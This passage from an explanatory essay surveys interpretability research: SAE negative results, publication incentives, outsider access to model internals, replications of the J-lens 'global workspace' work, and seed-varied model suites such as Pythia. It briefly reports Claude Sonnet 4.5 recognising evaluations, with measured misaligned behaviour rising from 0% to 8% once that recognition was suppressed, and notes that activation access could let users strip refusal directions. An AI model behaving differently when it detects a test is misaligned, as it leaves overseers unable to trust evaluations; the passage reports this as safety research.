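Sam Marks, who had used SAE features in his own research, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have won this test, and that the result was more informative about the limits of interpretability on such tasks than about SAEs in particular. One of the researchers replied that the decision to change direction also rested on several other failed applications and on known faults in SAEs. The team had itself become less sure that an ideal SAE should beat an ordinary probe at this task. The decision may have been sensible, but this experiment alone would not have justified it.

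The team posted these findings on a forum because it did not consider them suitable for a paper. A moderator featured the post, partly because it reported negative results. Informal publication can therefore be quick and bring some recognition for work that might otherwise go unpublished. Other specialists also criticised the work in public, although nobody had formally reviewed it before it was posted.

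But formal venues do accept negative results. ICML published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simpler methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first seemed promising, such as finding misleading patterns in data. The two studies share some researchers, including Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the same project, shows the incentive problem more clearly. It describes how the team repeatedly got good results for SAEs, looked harder for a strong alternative, and found that the advantage disappeared. It adds that the team "really wanted SAEs to win". A team with less time, or with a deadline, could have published the first good result.

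These negative results came about a year and a half after Anthropic's announcement, which is not obviously slow for a young field. But it may have mattered who reported them. Lee Sharkey describes the DeepMind post as apparently "the straw that broke the camel's back". The same findings from an unknown student might have had much less effect. A single case can't test that, but DeepMind's team seems to have done a lot to end a wave that Anthropic's team had helped to start.

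### What companies have reason to publish

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues say companies have contributed significantly to the field, but warn that, compared with universities, companies publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may disclose little about their work. For example, a company might publish a method that makes its models look controllable but not report a case where the method failed.

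In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI systems being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues call this false, describe it as lobbying against regulation, and use it as their example of a commercial interest distorting the evidence. The example shows that someone with money at stake can exaggerate published research, but not that an AI laboratory withheld any.

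The DeepMind post is some evidence against a general habit of hiding bad news, since the team publicised the failure of a method it had invested heavily in. However, SAEs were a research tool, so their failure was unlikely to harm product sales. A company would have a stronger reason to withhold evidence that one of its commercial models was hiding something from users.

Measuring selective publication requires knowing which studies companies started as well as which they published. Medical researchers can sometimes make this comparison because they register clinical trials in advance. Interpretability has no comparable register, and outsiders generally cannot repeat the published studies on a company's closed models, so the warning about selective publication is based on the companies' motives and on informed opinion.

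### Does the field lack a paradigm?

Some researchers think interpretability's lack of a shared framework is a deeper problem than its career incentives. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the theories, methods and standards that a scientific community shares, and *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* draws on his view that research without one is mostly random fact-gathering. If that describes interpretability, its findings fail to accumulate because researchers have no shared framework to fit them into, and better career incentives would not supply one.

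Lee Sharkey argues that interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition that explains thought in terms of networks of simple units. The idea that a network spreads a representation across many neurons comes from these fields, and disabling part of a model resembles damaging part of a brain to see what stops working.

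Within this paradigm he identifies two waves, each with its own standard for a worthwhile contribution. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained any understandable structure, so finding and documenting some was enough. Because a single network can prove that such structure exists, it was reasonable to study one model at a time, and we don't need career incentives to explain the habit. It became a problem when researchers began to assume that the same structures existed in other models.

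The second wave began in 2022 and produced the work on SAEs. Sharkey thinks it entered a crisis in 2025, as unsolved problems built up. He hopes the next wave will come partly from parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's parameters into pieces that each carry out one mechanism. His team works on this method, and he acknowledges that it is not yet robust or scalable enough to prove its value.

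Sharkey calls his account subjective and accepts that interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. The two sides may therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. He also says the field still has no satisfactory definition of a feature. Giving more credit for replication would not produce a definition, but it might make the lack of one harder to ignore.

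### Would rewards for practical use help findings generalise?

Google DeepMind's team responded to its disappointment with SAEs by changing what it counted as success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems it considers important for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that researchers can test today. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and designs complicated ones only if these fail. It also called on other researchers to take the same approach, so a large laboratory was again trying to influence the field's agenda.

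Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. This made its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. Researchers suppressed this recognition with a simple technique, subtracting a direction from the model's activations. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to 8%, which showed that the original test had understated it.

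Christopher Potts (2025) had written only months earlier, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that he still had no success story to offer in AI safety. He pointed out that, as far as the public knew, OpenAI had found and fixed GPT-4o's excessive flattery without identifying any circuit. The Claude result is at least a partial answer to his point, because researchers learned something about a model's safety by changing its internal activations.

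It is less clear that rewarding such results would produce findings that hold in other models. Practical tests can improve methods. The DeepMind team compared SAEs with a strong alternative and tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and either test could have exposed a result that held only under favourable conditions. But an engineer testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not need the same direction to exist in Gemma, and can repeat the procedure to find a new direction when the next Claude model arrives. Rewarding practical solutions would encourage procedures that work on many models, but the findings could still be specific to each model.

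The cost of repeating the work affects whether anyone will look for a general finding. Suppose that finding a mechanism in one model costs $c$, company $i$ maintains $n_i$ models, and establishing a general result that makes these separate searches unnecessary costs $G$. The company saves money by funding the general study only if

$$n_i c > G,$$

whereas all the companies together save money if

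$$c\sum_i n_i > G.$$

If searching one model takes two weeks, the general study takes forty, and ten companies have five models each, the study would save each company ten weeks of searching and all ten together a hundred. No company would do the study on its own, although all ten would be better off sharing the work. This assumes they would trust the general result enough to skip the separate searches, which an auditor of a dangerous model probably should not do.

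*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* partly addresses this problem. One of its proposed criteria is whether a finding carries over to other seeds, architectures and model sizes without researchers having to rediscover it. This would reward general findings, but it is one criterion among several, and a reviewer could still be impressed by a useful repair to a single product. How much the criteria helped findings accumulate would depend on how much weight reviewers gave to transfer.

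Proxy tasks can also stop tracking the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports DeepMind's approach, objects that the team does not explain how researchers would notice if this happened. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises the plan to judge interpretability by its results on such tasks. SAE researchers had already worked hard to improve scores that turned out to be poor guides to practical value. Detecting harmful prompts is closer to a real use than rebuilding activations is, but a field that optimised for it could make a similar mistake.

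David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts that exploratory work should continue. Research on induction heads supports his argument. It began as an attempt to understand how language models continue patterns. Potts credits it with improvements to state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* says it influenced the design of one of them, Mamba.

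Both sources claim that research on induction heads influenced the designers, but neither shows that the designers would have failed without it. Potts also counts almost any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, which makes it easy to credit interpretability with progress. Still, the example suggests that practical rewards and general findings go together when people design new architectures. A designer needs to know what many existing models have in common, and so will value a finding more if it holds widely, while someone maintaining one product has much less reason to care whether it does.

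## What can researchers outside the AI companies examine?

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that worries about powerful AI systems motivate much interpretability research, but most of its methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies keep private for their most capable models. Better career incentives would not give outside researchers this access. A university that paid people only to check old results still could not check a claim about the internals of Anthropic's Claude.

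### Five levels of access

Outsiders usually use a closed model through an API, which sends their requests to the company's computers and returns the replies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, listed the closed models named below as accessible through an API in May 2026.

| Access | Questions a researcher can answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | What does the model do, and how does its answer change with the prompt? | Closed models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, unless the company also returns probabilities |
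| Output probabilities | How close was the model to giving another answer? | Some closed models, at the company's discretion; all open-weight models |
| Internals through a hosted service | Which components carry some information, and which cause a behaviour? | Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Downloadable weights | The same, and does the mechanism survive if the whole model is retrained? | GLM-5.3, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 27B |
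| Weights, checkpoints and training data | When did a mechanism form, and which data or random choices affected it? | Pythia, OLMo 2 |

If a researcher adds a distracting sentence to the Mary-and-John prompt, the probability of "Mary" might fall from 0.99 to 0.60. "Mary" would still be the most likely answer, so someone who sees only that answer would miss the change. Sampling 100 answers would reveal the drop, with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. But neither the samples nor the probabilities show which attention heads the added sentence affected.

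### What a large model costs to study

Models that are free to download may still cost money to run. Researchers usually load each parameter in two bytes, so a model with $N$ parameters needs $2N$ bytes of memory for its weights. The last column shows how many processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, are needed to hold the weights.

| Parameters | Memory for weights | Processors |
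|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.82 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |

The smallest of these models is the same size as the largest ones in Trott's experiment on previous-token heads. A server typically holds eight H100s, so the 405-billion-parameter model needs two servers and software that divides each calculation between them.

Activations take up more space. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and produces 16,384 numbers per token at each one. Saving them all at two bytes each takes

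$$126 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \approx 4.1 \text{ million bytes}$$

per token, or about 4.1 terabytes for a million tokens. Researchers can save less by choosing a few layers. They can also store each weight in one byte, which brings the model down to 405 gigabytes and lets it fit on one server, but the rounding may disturb the activations they want to study.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% had used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models existed, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and hardware partly explain why researchers didn't use them.

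That is plausible, but the survey does not show whether researchers choose small models because of cost or convention. Someone who picks GPT-2 small because it has ready-made SAEs and reference circuits would look the same in these figures as someone who could not afford a larger model. A better test would be whether researchers switch to larger models when someone else provides the hardware.

### Running experiments on a shared model

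The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) makes such a test possible. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and it gives researchers free access to the internals of large open models. They use it through NNsight, a free software package. An experiment runs as follows:

1. On an ordinary computer, the researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read, change and save.
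2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model. Nothing has run yet.
3. The researcher sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model in memory.
4. NDIF runs the model, carries out the operations along the way, and returns the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in a middle layer to a high value. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". This change takes three lines of code, and the researcher can send the experiment to NDIF by adding one setting.

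NNsight supports nearly everything that researchers can do with PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, including activation patching, calculating gradients and training. But an experiment cannot use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because the network computes layer 10 first. The researcher would have to save the activation and use it in a second run.

Ten teams that each loaded their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need 8.1 terabytes of memory for the weights, whereas NDIF can run all their experiments on one shared copy. Because the graph is a file separate from the model, another team can also run the same intervention. That would remove some of the problems, such as missing code and unusual set-ups, that made other work hard to rerun.

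NDIF can load only what developers have released, which excludes Claude and any intermediate Llama checkpoint that Meta never published. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20b among its models and offers to load others on request, including checkpoints. The largest model listed dates from 2024, so a researcher who wants a recent large model may have to request it or find other hardware.

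Researchers who use an open-weight model through a hosted service may not have access to its internals either. Jetstream, an American research cloud, offered four open-weight models in October 2026, including gpt-oss-120b, through a chat page and an API like OpenAI's (*Inference Service Overview*, 2026). Researchers can use these to study what the models write, but they have to run a model elsewhere to patch an attention head.

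### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Some of the best-known recent findings concern models whose internals outsiders cannot examine. In 2025, Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which map how the features active on a particular prompt influence one another and the output. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, notes that this work traced reasoning through several unstated steps, rhyme planning, and circuits that handle several languages.

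In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues) reported a further discovery in Claude. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems and a small shared channel, the workspace, that makes selected information available to all of them.

Their method extends an older one, the logit lens. A model produces its next token by converting the activation at its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works poorly when later layers represent information differently. The new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers do on average:

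$$\text{Logit lens: } W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l) \qquad\qquad \text{J-lens: } W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $\text{norm}$ rescales it, and $W_U$ converts the result into scores. $J_l$ measures the average effect, over many texts, of a small change at layer $l$ and position $t$ on the last layer, $L$, at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The J-lens therefore picks out words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, even if not next.

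Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Using the J-lens, the researchers found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

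They also gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Anthropic concludes that Claude uses these patterns for flexible reasoning but not for routine tasks such as grammar.

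The most striking examples make the swaps look more reliable than they are. In one set of experiments, researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, and checked whether the answers to questions about it changed to match. *J-Space* reports that they did in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

### Have outsiders reproduced it?

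Anthropic released the code and worked with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, on a demonstration that uses open-weight models. Outsiders can therefore test whether the finding generalises, but they cannot reproduce it in Claude, where Anthropic found it, because Anthropic did not release Claude's weights.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran the most thorough outside test with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he was mentoring. Nanda describes the test in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Anthropic shared a draft of the paper in advance, and the team applied the paper's method to Qwen 3.6 27B.

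| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping a concept | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Tasks involving several languages or typing errors | Held |
| Recalling facts in several steps | Unclear |
| Planning rhymes; arithmetic | Failed |

The most instructive result is the unclear one, which concerns whether a model uses an intermediate step to reach an answer. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first identify France and then look up its capital. If so, swapping its internal pattern for "France" with another country's should change the answer. But the patterns for "France" and "Paris" may be similar, so the swap could change the answer only because it also disturbs the pattern for "Paris". In Claude, swapping the intermediate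 step was more effective than swapping the answer at the relevant layers, which counts against this alternative. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so the experiment did not establish that the model used an intermediate step.

Nanda accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a shared form, and thinks the Qwen tests successfully replicated the core findings. He suggests that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic came from mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities. Qwen may also work differently from Claude, or the claims about Claude may be partly wrong. Someone with access to Claude could distinguish these possibilities by running the same code on both models.

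The tests also bear on the 2025 work on attribution graphs, which had already reported planned rhymes and reasoning in steps. Anthropic has now found both in a newer Claude model with a different method, which makes them more credible as findings about Claude. There is less supporting evidence from outside Anthropic. Anyone can use the open-source software circuit-tracer to draw attribution graphs for some open models, but the tests on Qwen clearly support only the multilingual results. Neuronpedia also reports that it could not reproduce rhyme planning in a small Qwen model with another technique.

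Results from smaller models are mixed. *J-Space* tried a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the J-lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed nothing relevant until after layer 26. This result comes from a single prompt, and nobody changed the activations to see whether the answer would change too.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner with an old Mac, found the opposite. The logit lens was better at identifying GPT-2 small's next token at all 11 layers tested. That comparison favours the logit lens, which is designed to show the next token, but the J-lens also did worse on the five tokens after that, where it should have had an advantage. The post's checks make a simple coding error unlikely, though it did not test any swaps. It also cites earlier evidence that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.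 The result is weak evidence about Claude, but it suggests that GPT-2 small, the field's favourite small model, would be a poor substitute for Claude in this line of research.

Computing power was not the main obstacle to these tests. Fitting a lens requires one backward pass (a calculation that traces effects back through the network) per text for every number in an activation. Qwen 3.6 27B has 5,120 of these numbers, so Nanda's 25 texts required 128,000 passes. His team found that far fewer texts than Anthropic's 1,000 were enough. With four texts, they fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight processors, though they checked that lens less carefully. Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for 36 open models. These lenses make further tests easier, but fitting a lens does not by itself confirm any of the claims about a workspace.

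### A negative result that nobody outside can interpret

An attempt to repeat another Anthropic study was harder to interpret. In the original study, Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept promptly and coherently in about 20% of trials.

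*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, by an independent researcher, reports no successes in 400 trials. The researcher ran 20 trials at each combination of concept, strength and prompt format. If Llama had succeeded 20% of the time at any one of them, the chance of seeing no success there would have been only

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012.$$

So Llama probably did not match Claude at any of the settings tested. But the researcher could afford to test only two concepts, and had to round each weight to one byte to fit the model on eight rented H100s. This rounding or a difference in the injection software could explain the failure. The researcher thinks it more likely that Anthropic trains Claude in a way that makes such reports possible. Running the new code on Claude Opus 4.1 would at least show whether the software caused the failure, but only Anthropic can do that.

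### When a company retires a model

Outsiders lose even their limited access to a closed model when the company stops offering it. An attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku may imply that the model will make mistakes on a certain kind of rhyme. Outsiders can test this by asking the model for such rhymes, but only until Anthropic retires it.

Testing the next Claude model would not settle whether the original finding was correct, because the next model is a different model instance, in Trott's terms. A failed prediction might mean only that the two models write rhymes differently. Anthropic could rerun the study if it had kept the original model's weights, but outsiders would depend on the company to do it. Researchers can still test claims about GPT-2 small because they have their own copies. If NDIF stopped hosting an open model, someone else could load it.

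Companies may also replace a model while keeping its commercial name. Researchers can record the exact version, as Epoch AI does with identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", so that later readers know which model was studied even if they can no longer repeat the work.

### Does closed access still matter?

Open models are not far behind closed ones in ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

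Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on, and suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

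Even eight months is short compared with the age of the models researchers often study. Someone working on GPT-2 small in 2026 is seven years behind, and companies' decisions to keep their newest models closed explain only a small part of that delay. For many questions about what language models can do internally, a recent open model is good enough and far more informative than GPT-2.

However, models with similar capabilities can have different mechanisms. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, could all add, but they did so in different ways. An open model might match Claude's test scores four months later and never develop the mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude, or it might have had that mechanism all along. Researchers can therefore use Epoch's estimate to predict how long they will probably wait for an open model of similar ability, but not whether a finding about Claude will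 hold in it.

The lag also does not matter to an auditor of a particular closed model, because a similar open model could only suggest what to look for.

### Why companies restrict access, and what they could share

Companies have serious reasons not to publish weights. A developer cannot recall published weights or see how people use them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company that serves a model from its own computers can at least watch for such requests and block them.

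Protecting trade secrets is another reason to limit access, and even output probabilities can reveal some of them. A model with $d$ numbers in its last activation computes all its token scores from those numbers. Every complete list of scores is therefore a combination of the same $d$ patterns, and an outsider who collects many lists can find $d$ by counting the patterns. Someone who could read the activations directly would see $d$ immediately and could also train a rival model to imitate the activations.

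Companies could still allow some kinds of inspection without handing over their models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for "structured access", which would let researchers see more than ordinary APIs allow. For instance, a company could run an outsider's patching experiment and return only the scores. For a model with 144 attention heads, that could be as few as 144 numbers, one per head. These would be enough to test a claim about which heads matter, and would reveal far less than the activations.

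NNsight's intervention graphs could serve as the format for such requests, since they already separate the experiment from the model. But a company would have to limit what the graphs could do, because a user who can save any value could save the weights, and one who can change activations might be able to switch off the model's refusals by removing the direction that controls them. The company could allow only approved operations, screen the outputs, or restrict the service to researchers it has vetted. Each of these measures would make some experiments impossible, and the company could use its control over which experiments are permitted to exclude those most likely to embarrass it.

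Inviting evaluators to work inside an AI company would reduce the risk of leaks, but they might still see only the text that a model produces. To check a mechanistic claim, they would need permission to read and change the model's activations. Other researchers could build on the evaluators' results only if the evaluators were also free to publish them, including results that contradicted the company's account.

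## What can shared model suites show, and what can they not?

A model suite can help researchers work out what causes a circuit to form, because its developers train several models the same way except for one chosen difference. A model from a single training run can't show by itself whether a surprising circuit results from the architecture, the training data or the random starting weights. This limit applies to GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 405B and most other models that anyone can download, and it would apply to Claude even if a researcher could read and change every activation.

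In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artefact, the weights that researchers download, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data and the way of choosing starting weights. Most published results on models like BERT came from a few artefacts, but researchers often wanted to draw conclusions about the procedure. So the team, at Google Research, trained 25 models using nearly the same procedure as BERT's, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training examples from one model to the next, and released them all.

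The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models on most benchmarks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. Some of this may be due to chance in the original run. It may also be due to differences in training, because Sellam and colleagues could not get BERT's exact training data and made small changes to the training procedure.

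### Changing one thing at a time

A suite can also vary factors other than the seed. For *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. If the smallest and largest models differ at step 10,000, the difference can't come from the text they were trained on. EleutherAI also trained a second set of eight on the same collection of text after removing near-duplicate documents.

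Researchers had been using the older GPT-Neo models as if they formed a suite. But the models differed in training code, data and tokenization, so a difference between a small model and a large one had several possible causes.

Because Pythia's data and checkpoints are public, researchers can also rerun part of a model's training with a change. Biderman and colleagues did this to test whether the pronouns in training data affect gender bias. They took models of four sizes with 7% of training left, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the training again. On a test of which pronouns the models match with occupations, all four gave fewer stereotypical answers than before. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Since the rest of the text and its order had not changed, the pronouns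 are the obvious explanation.

"Size" is a less precise factor than "pronouns". The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 16 layers and 8 attention heads per layer, whereas the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. If a circuit appears earlier in one of these models than in the other, the cause could be the number of parameters, layers or heads. Most other pairs of sizes also differ in learning rate. Biderman and colleagues followed common practice for each size, so the models are realistic but differ in several ways at once.

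Pythia also had only one run for each combination of size and dataset, so a difference between two sizes could be due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added runs with nine more seeds at each of five of the smaller model sizes. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) had already released five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which Gurnee and colleagues used in their search for universal neurons.

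At a larger scale, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Fully open model families allow other comparisons between large models. The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints from many points in OLMo's training, and LLM360 has done the same for Amber and Crystal. SmolLM3 has checkpoints from three documented training stages.

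| Suite | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | One size, BERT-Base | 25 | 29 for five runs, 1 for the rest | Starting weights and data order |
| Stanford GPT-2 (2021) | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | 610 | Seed, size |
| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | 2 per size | 154 | Size, removal of duplicates |
| Llama-2-7B seeds (2024) | 7B | 10 | 21, not public as of 2025 | Starting weights |
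| PolyPythias (2025) | 14M to 410M | 10 per size, including the original | 154 | Starting weights and data order, size |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B | One main run per size | Many | Size |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Includes 7B | One main run per size | Many | Newer recipe than OLMo 2 |
| Amber and Crystal (2023) | 7B | 1 each | Many | Mostly prose or mostly code |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3B | 1 | Several from each stage | Training stage |

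In this table, "seed" means different things for different models. Madaan and colleagues kept the order of the data fixed, so their models show only the effect of different starting weights. In the PolyPythias, a new seed changes both the starting weights and how the software combines documents into training sequences. For the 160-million-parameter size, van der Wal and colleagues added three runs that change only the data and three that change only the starting weights. Someone who found that a circuit varied between the ordinary seeds could use these six runs to check which of the two caused the variation.

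Amber and Crystal each have only one training run, so a difference between their circuits could be due to chance rather than to their training data. Madaan and colleagues' results give some idea of how large chance differences are in benchmark scores. At the end of training, the standard deviation between their seeds was 0.87 percentage points on a set of school science questions. Two runs with this spread would have to differ by about $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.87 \approx 2.4$ points before chance became an unlikely explanation. On a small programming test, where the average score was only 12%, the same calculation gives nearly 5 points. These thresholds are probably too low for Amber and Crystal, since Madaan and colleagues did not vary the order of the data. Nobody has published similar figures for circuits in models of this size.

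### What fifty training runs showed

In March 2025, van der Wal and colleagues released 45 new Pythia training runs with 154 checkpoints each, or 6,930 checkpoints in total. They studied these runs together with the five original Pythia runs at the same model sizes, examining answers to multiple-choice questions, the linguistic information that probes could extract, and statistics of the weights.

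On average, the runs were very similar. Their scores began to rise at about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and the information available to probes levelled off at about 10,000 steps. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the tasks that any of them could do.

Models with similar scores can still answer different questions correctly. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the original run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the agreement between two sets of answers after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

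$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they chose independently. With four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so two models that agreed on 62.5% of the questions would have a kappa of $(0.625-0.25)/0.75 = 0.5$. Kappa is 1 when all the answers are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

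Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The models could do very little at the peak, and Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that they agreed because they were all choosing the same wrong answers. At a kappa of 0.5, two seeds of the same size would disagree on more than a third of four-option questions.

A kappa of 0.5 still shows that the seeds have much in common. The original 410-million-parameter model gets 52% of the easier science questions right. If two models with that score were right on unrelated sets of questions and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on only about 35% of the questions. But someone explaining why a model gave a particular wrong answer should expect many other seeds to have answered differently. An explanation of what the model does on average is more likely to apply to those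 seeds too.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used a finer measure on the same suite. Kappa counts two models as agreeing if one gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, since both choose "Mary". The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole set of probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

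If the remaining probability goes to "John", the divergence in this example is about 0.23. It would be zero only if the two models gave every token the same probability.

By this measure, seeds became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and slowly became more alike again after that. The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the seeds were growing apart. In the last phase, the larger models converged faster, while the smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had been before training.

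If seeds of larger models agree more, a study of 14-million-parameter seeds may exaggerate how much a mechanism varies in the models people use. Seeds also agreed more about common words and function words, such as "the", than about rare words and nouns. A circuit that chooses between "is" and "are" might therefore look more consistent across seeds than one that recalls a fact, whatever method researchers use to find it.

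### The two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, did worse than the others. Both had loss spikes, which are sudden increases in prediction error during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found no other outliers among the fifty runs.

They looked in the weights for earlier signs of trouble. For each checkpoint they calculated statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs moved through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this order long before their scores fell. They entered one of the states too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one.

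The sequence of states could become a useful warning of a poor run, but it isn't one yet. It identified the poor runs reliably only when it covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time a developer has already paid for most of the run. Van der Wal and colleagues could also use states learned from smaller models, except the very smallest, to tell which 410-million-parameter runs would do badly. But they had only ten runs to predict, and most of the variation came from two outliers, so a method that identified those two would look very accurate.

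The commonly used 410-million-parameter Pythia model is seed 0, which trained normally. If EleutherAI had originally released seed 4, one of two outliers among the ten seeds, researchers might have spent two years describing its peculiarities as properties of Pythia. Even a suite of five seeds could have missed the problem, because five seeds picked at random from the ten would include neither outlier 22% of the time.

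None of these analyses included a search for circuits. Van der Wal and colleagues propose using the suite to test whether the changes of state coincide with the formation of circuits, but they point out that early changes happen at nearly the same time in every seed of a given size. If a change of state and a circuit both always appear at about step 1,000, researchers can't tell from the timing whether one causes the other. They would have to intervene in training, for example by preventing the circuit from forming and checking whether the change of state still happens.

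### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose a researcher finds the same mechanism in every seed of a suite. Some of the seeds that nobody trained might still lack it. If a share $q$ of all possible runs lacks the mechanism, the chance that $n$ independent runs will all have it is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

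| Seeds, all with the mechanism | Up to this share of runs could lack it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Original GPT-2 small |
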